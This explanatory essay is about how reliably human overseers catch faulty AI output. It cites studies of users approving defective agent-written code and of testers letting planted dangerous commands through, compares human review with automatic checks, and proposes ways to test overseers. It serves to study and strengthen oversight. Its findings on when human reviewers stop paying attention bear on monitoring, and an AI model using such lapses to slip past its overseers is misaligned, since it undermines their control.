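Even skilled users can confidently approve faulty work. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI assistants about times they had accepted output without checking it carefully. Some said they checked less after repeated success. One explained, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." People also said they checked less when they were in a hurry or the task was unimportant. So some chose to check less, as the clerk did, while others noticed only afterwards that they had not been paying attention.

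The researchers then gave 36 participants six programming tasks each. An AI agent wrote the code, and the participants had to make sure it met the requirements before handing it over. On two tasks the code had a defect that the automatic checks missed, on two it had a defect that the checks caught, and on two it was correct. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

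People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though fixing it may account for some of the difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

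A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and people did no better overall after a visible failure than before one.

Halfway through the session, people learned how well their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, which could be due to the feedback, practice or both. Their confidence hardly changed. So people can catch more errors without feeling less sure of themselves, and an organisation can't use its overseers' confidence to judge how well they are doing.

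### How approval habits change with experience

People who use AI agents at work have to decide how closely to supervise them. They can approve each action in advance, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls being "in the loop", or they can let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, which it calls being "on the loop". As users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gain experience, they tend to move from approving each action to stepping in when needed.

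According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent, but in a different way.

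That may be right, but the figures don't measure how many errors people caught. Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise when people stop doing so, even if they were no more watchful. Only about a third of interruptions gave the agent missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

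Requiring users to approve every action is not necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users miss dangerous ones. But Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. They blocked about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

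This looks more like habit than admiration for the AI, though Anthropic does not report what testers thought of it. The fall during the session may be partly misleading, because people who approve requests quickly may reach the fiftieth request sooner. The testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer on a real project. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check.

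That check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six of the 116 it let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. For commands like these, requiring a person to approve each action adds very little to a good automatic check.

People may be more useful overseers when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't prove that they catch more errors. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but someone who has spent months approving everything may be badly prepared to do that.

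### How to test an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for the share of errors that an overseer should catch. An organisation can measure the share its own overseers catch by giving them a mix of right and wrong outputs and recording what they do with each.

A test of oversight has to measure how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, as well as how often they catch wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies signal detection theory to language models that review other AIs' recommendations. It argues that a more detailed account of how an AI reached a recommendation can make a reviewer more willing to reject it, even if it is correct.

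Overseers should also take the test under ordinary working conditions, with their usual workload and after a long run of correct outputs. A fresh reviewer who expects a test may do much better than the same person when tired and not expecting one. One way to do this is to plant errors in their everyday work.

The test should measure detection separately for each important kind of error, so it needs a lot of errors. If overseers catch 10 of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Even if they catch all 20, the true rate could be as low as 86%. A system that is 98% reliable makes only about 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, so an organisation that waited for real errors might need years to learn how well its overseers detect a rare kind of error.

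*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes monitoring from intervention, and a test of oversight should measure the two separately. An overseer may notice an error but lack the authority or courage to stop it, and more training in spotting errors won't fix that. It would also help to ask overseers beforehand how many of the system's outputs they expect to be right. If they expect 99% and the true figure is 90%, they overestimate the system's reliability, and the organisation can correct that belief before looking for other causes of missed errors.

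Finally, the organisation should compare the errors that get through with and without the overseer, using its existing automatic checks. If people catch only 20% of the commands that would wipe a database, the organisation should not rely on them to protect the data. It could remove the system's permission to delete data, or keep a backup the system cannot reach.
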